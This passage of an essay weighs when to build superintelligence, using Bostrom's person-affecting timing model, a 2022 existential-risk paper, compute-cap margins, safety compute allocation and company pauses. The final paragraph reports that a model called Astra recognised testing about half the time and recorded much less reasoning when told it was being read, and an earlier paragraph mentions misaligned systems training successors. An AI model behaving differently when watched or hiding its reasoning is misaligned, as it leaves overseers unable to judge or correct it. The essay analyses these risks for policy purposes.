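Delay also has a downside even if nobody catches up. About 170,000 people die every day, and aligned superintelligence might cure diseases and ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. The paper takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist.

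He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, since medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately then increases life expectancy if

(1 − chance that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended average remaining life to only 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

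A choice between launching now and never leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall over time while people keep dying of ordinary causes. Let p be the current risk from launching, m₀ today's yearly death rate and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. In this set-up, waiting longer increases life expectancy as long as

yearly fall in p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

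With Bostrom's life expectancies, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. At a risk of 20%, people should keep waiting while each year lowers the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points. If safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, the best waits are:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
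| 5% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 25% | 3.3 years | 6.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In Bostrom's own results, too, the best wait is longest when safety progress is fairly slow, because fast progress soon makes AI safe enough and very slow progress isn't worth waiting for. The best wait is usually under ten years. It gets longer if people care less about years far in the future, though a big improvement in the quality of life can reverse this. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes it shorter.

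In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom favours moving quickly to general AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. The rule above suggests why. If safety work lowers the risk by one percentage point a year now but by ten once researchers can study the finished system, waiting is worthwhile only after the system is built. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

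The late pause works only if the company is still in control when it begins. If a misaligned system has already helped to train its successors, or someone has stolen a copy, a pause just before full deployment comes too late. Bostrom's plan therefore needs the security that Christiano wants companies to build first.

### Other existential risks

Counting future generations can reverse the answer. The main downside of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime, which is much lower than the death rate of people alive today. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares this chance with the benefit of extra alignment research. Its guesses are that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers that risk by about one percentage point.

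The paper separates risks that accumulate every year, such as asteroids and nuclear war, from the risk of introducing a dangerous technology, which comes mostly at once. Using Toby Ord's estimates, it puts natural existential risks at 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percentage points a year. Nuclear war adds about 0.001 points a year. A year of research removes one point of risk, far more than both combined, so delay reduces total risk if these are the only other dangers.

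New technologies such as engineered pathogens are a stronger reason to hurry, because aligned superintelligence might protect people from them. The paper's rule is to delay as long as the other risks together add less than about one percentage point a year. Its numbers are very uncertain, and it assumes that alignment improves at a steady rate. It also notes that AI could be more dangerous after a delay if chips have accumulated or there is a war.

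The same numbers lead to a different conclusion under Bostrom's standard. At a risk of 50%, his model justifies waiting only if the risk falls by at least about 1.2 percentage points a year. One point is too little, so his standard favors launching immediately, while the 2022 paper's standard favors waiting. Better forecasts can't settle this disagreement because it is about whose interests count.

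### How added time becomes margin

Moving the critical date helps only if the readiness date doesn't move with it:

change in margin = delay to the critical date − delay to the readiness date

If a compute cap postpones the critical date by twelve months and safety work continues as planned, the margin grows by twelve months. If the cap also takes away compute that safety researchers need and delays their work by five months, the margin grows by seven. Switching off all chips for a year could delay the critical date and the safety work equally and gain nothing, at least for research that needs experiments.

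A good rule therefore slows capability research and leaves safety research alone. Anthropic's 14-day wait does this because it bars new models only from research that improves future models' capabilities. Safety researchers can use each new model at once, so they get a two-week head start with every generation. A ban on all research with new models would be easier to enforce but would remove that head start.

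Companies might also present capability research as safety research, and many projects are both. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish the code and results of all work done with their safety allocation, with limited exceptions. A company would then have little reason to use the allocation for capability research, because its competitors would benefit too. The project proposes a minimum safety allocation of about 5% of computing power at first, rising to about 25% if the system works. Requiring too much publication could make the research less useful, since companies might keep their most advanced methods out of it.

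Extra safety work can increase the margin without delaying the critical date. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk is lower to begin with. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on how productive the model assumes safety research to be.

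Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining may have helped more by speeding up security work than by slowing AI. If the engineers who fixed the 18,000 security issues finished the necessary security work even two weeks sooner, they gained several times the two or three days by which Lifland estimates the delay slowed AI. This increases the overall margin only if security work was holding everything else up.

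OpenAI's pause didn't solve the problem of how to test Astra reliably. According to Rodriguez, about half the time Astra could tell that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A longer pause would have helped with this only if researchers had used it to develop better tests.
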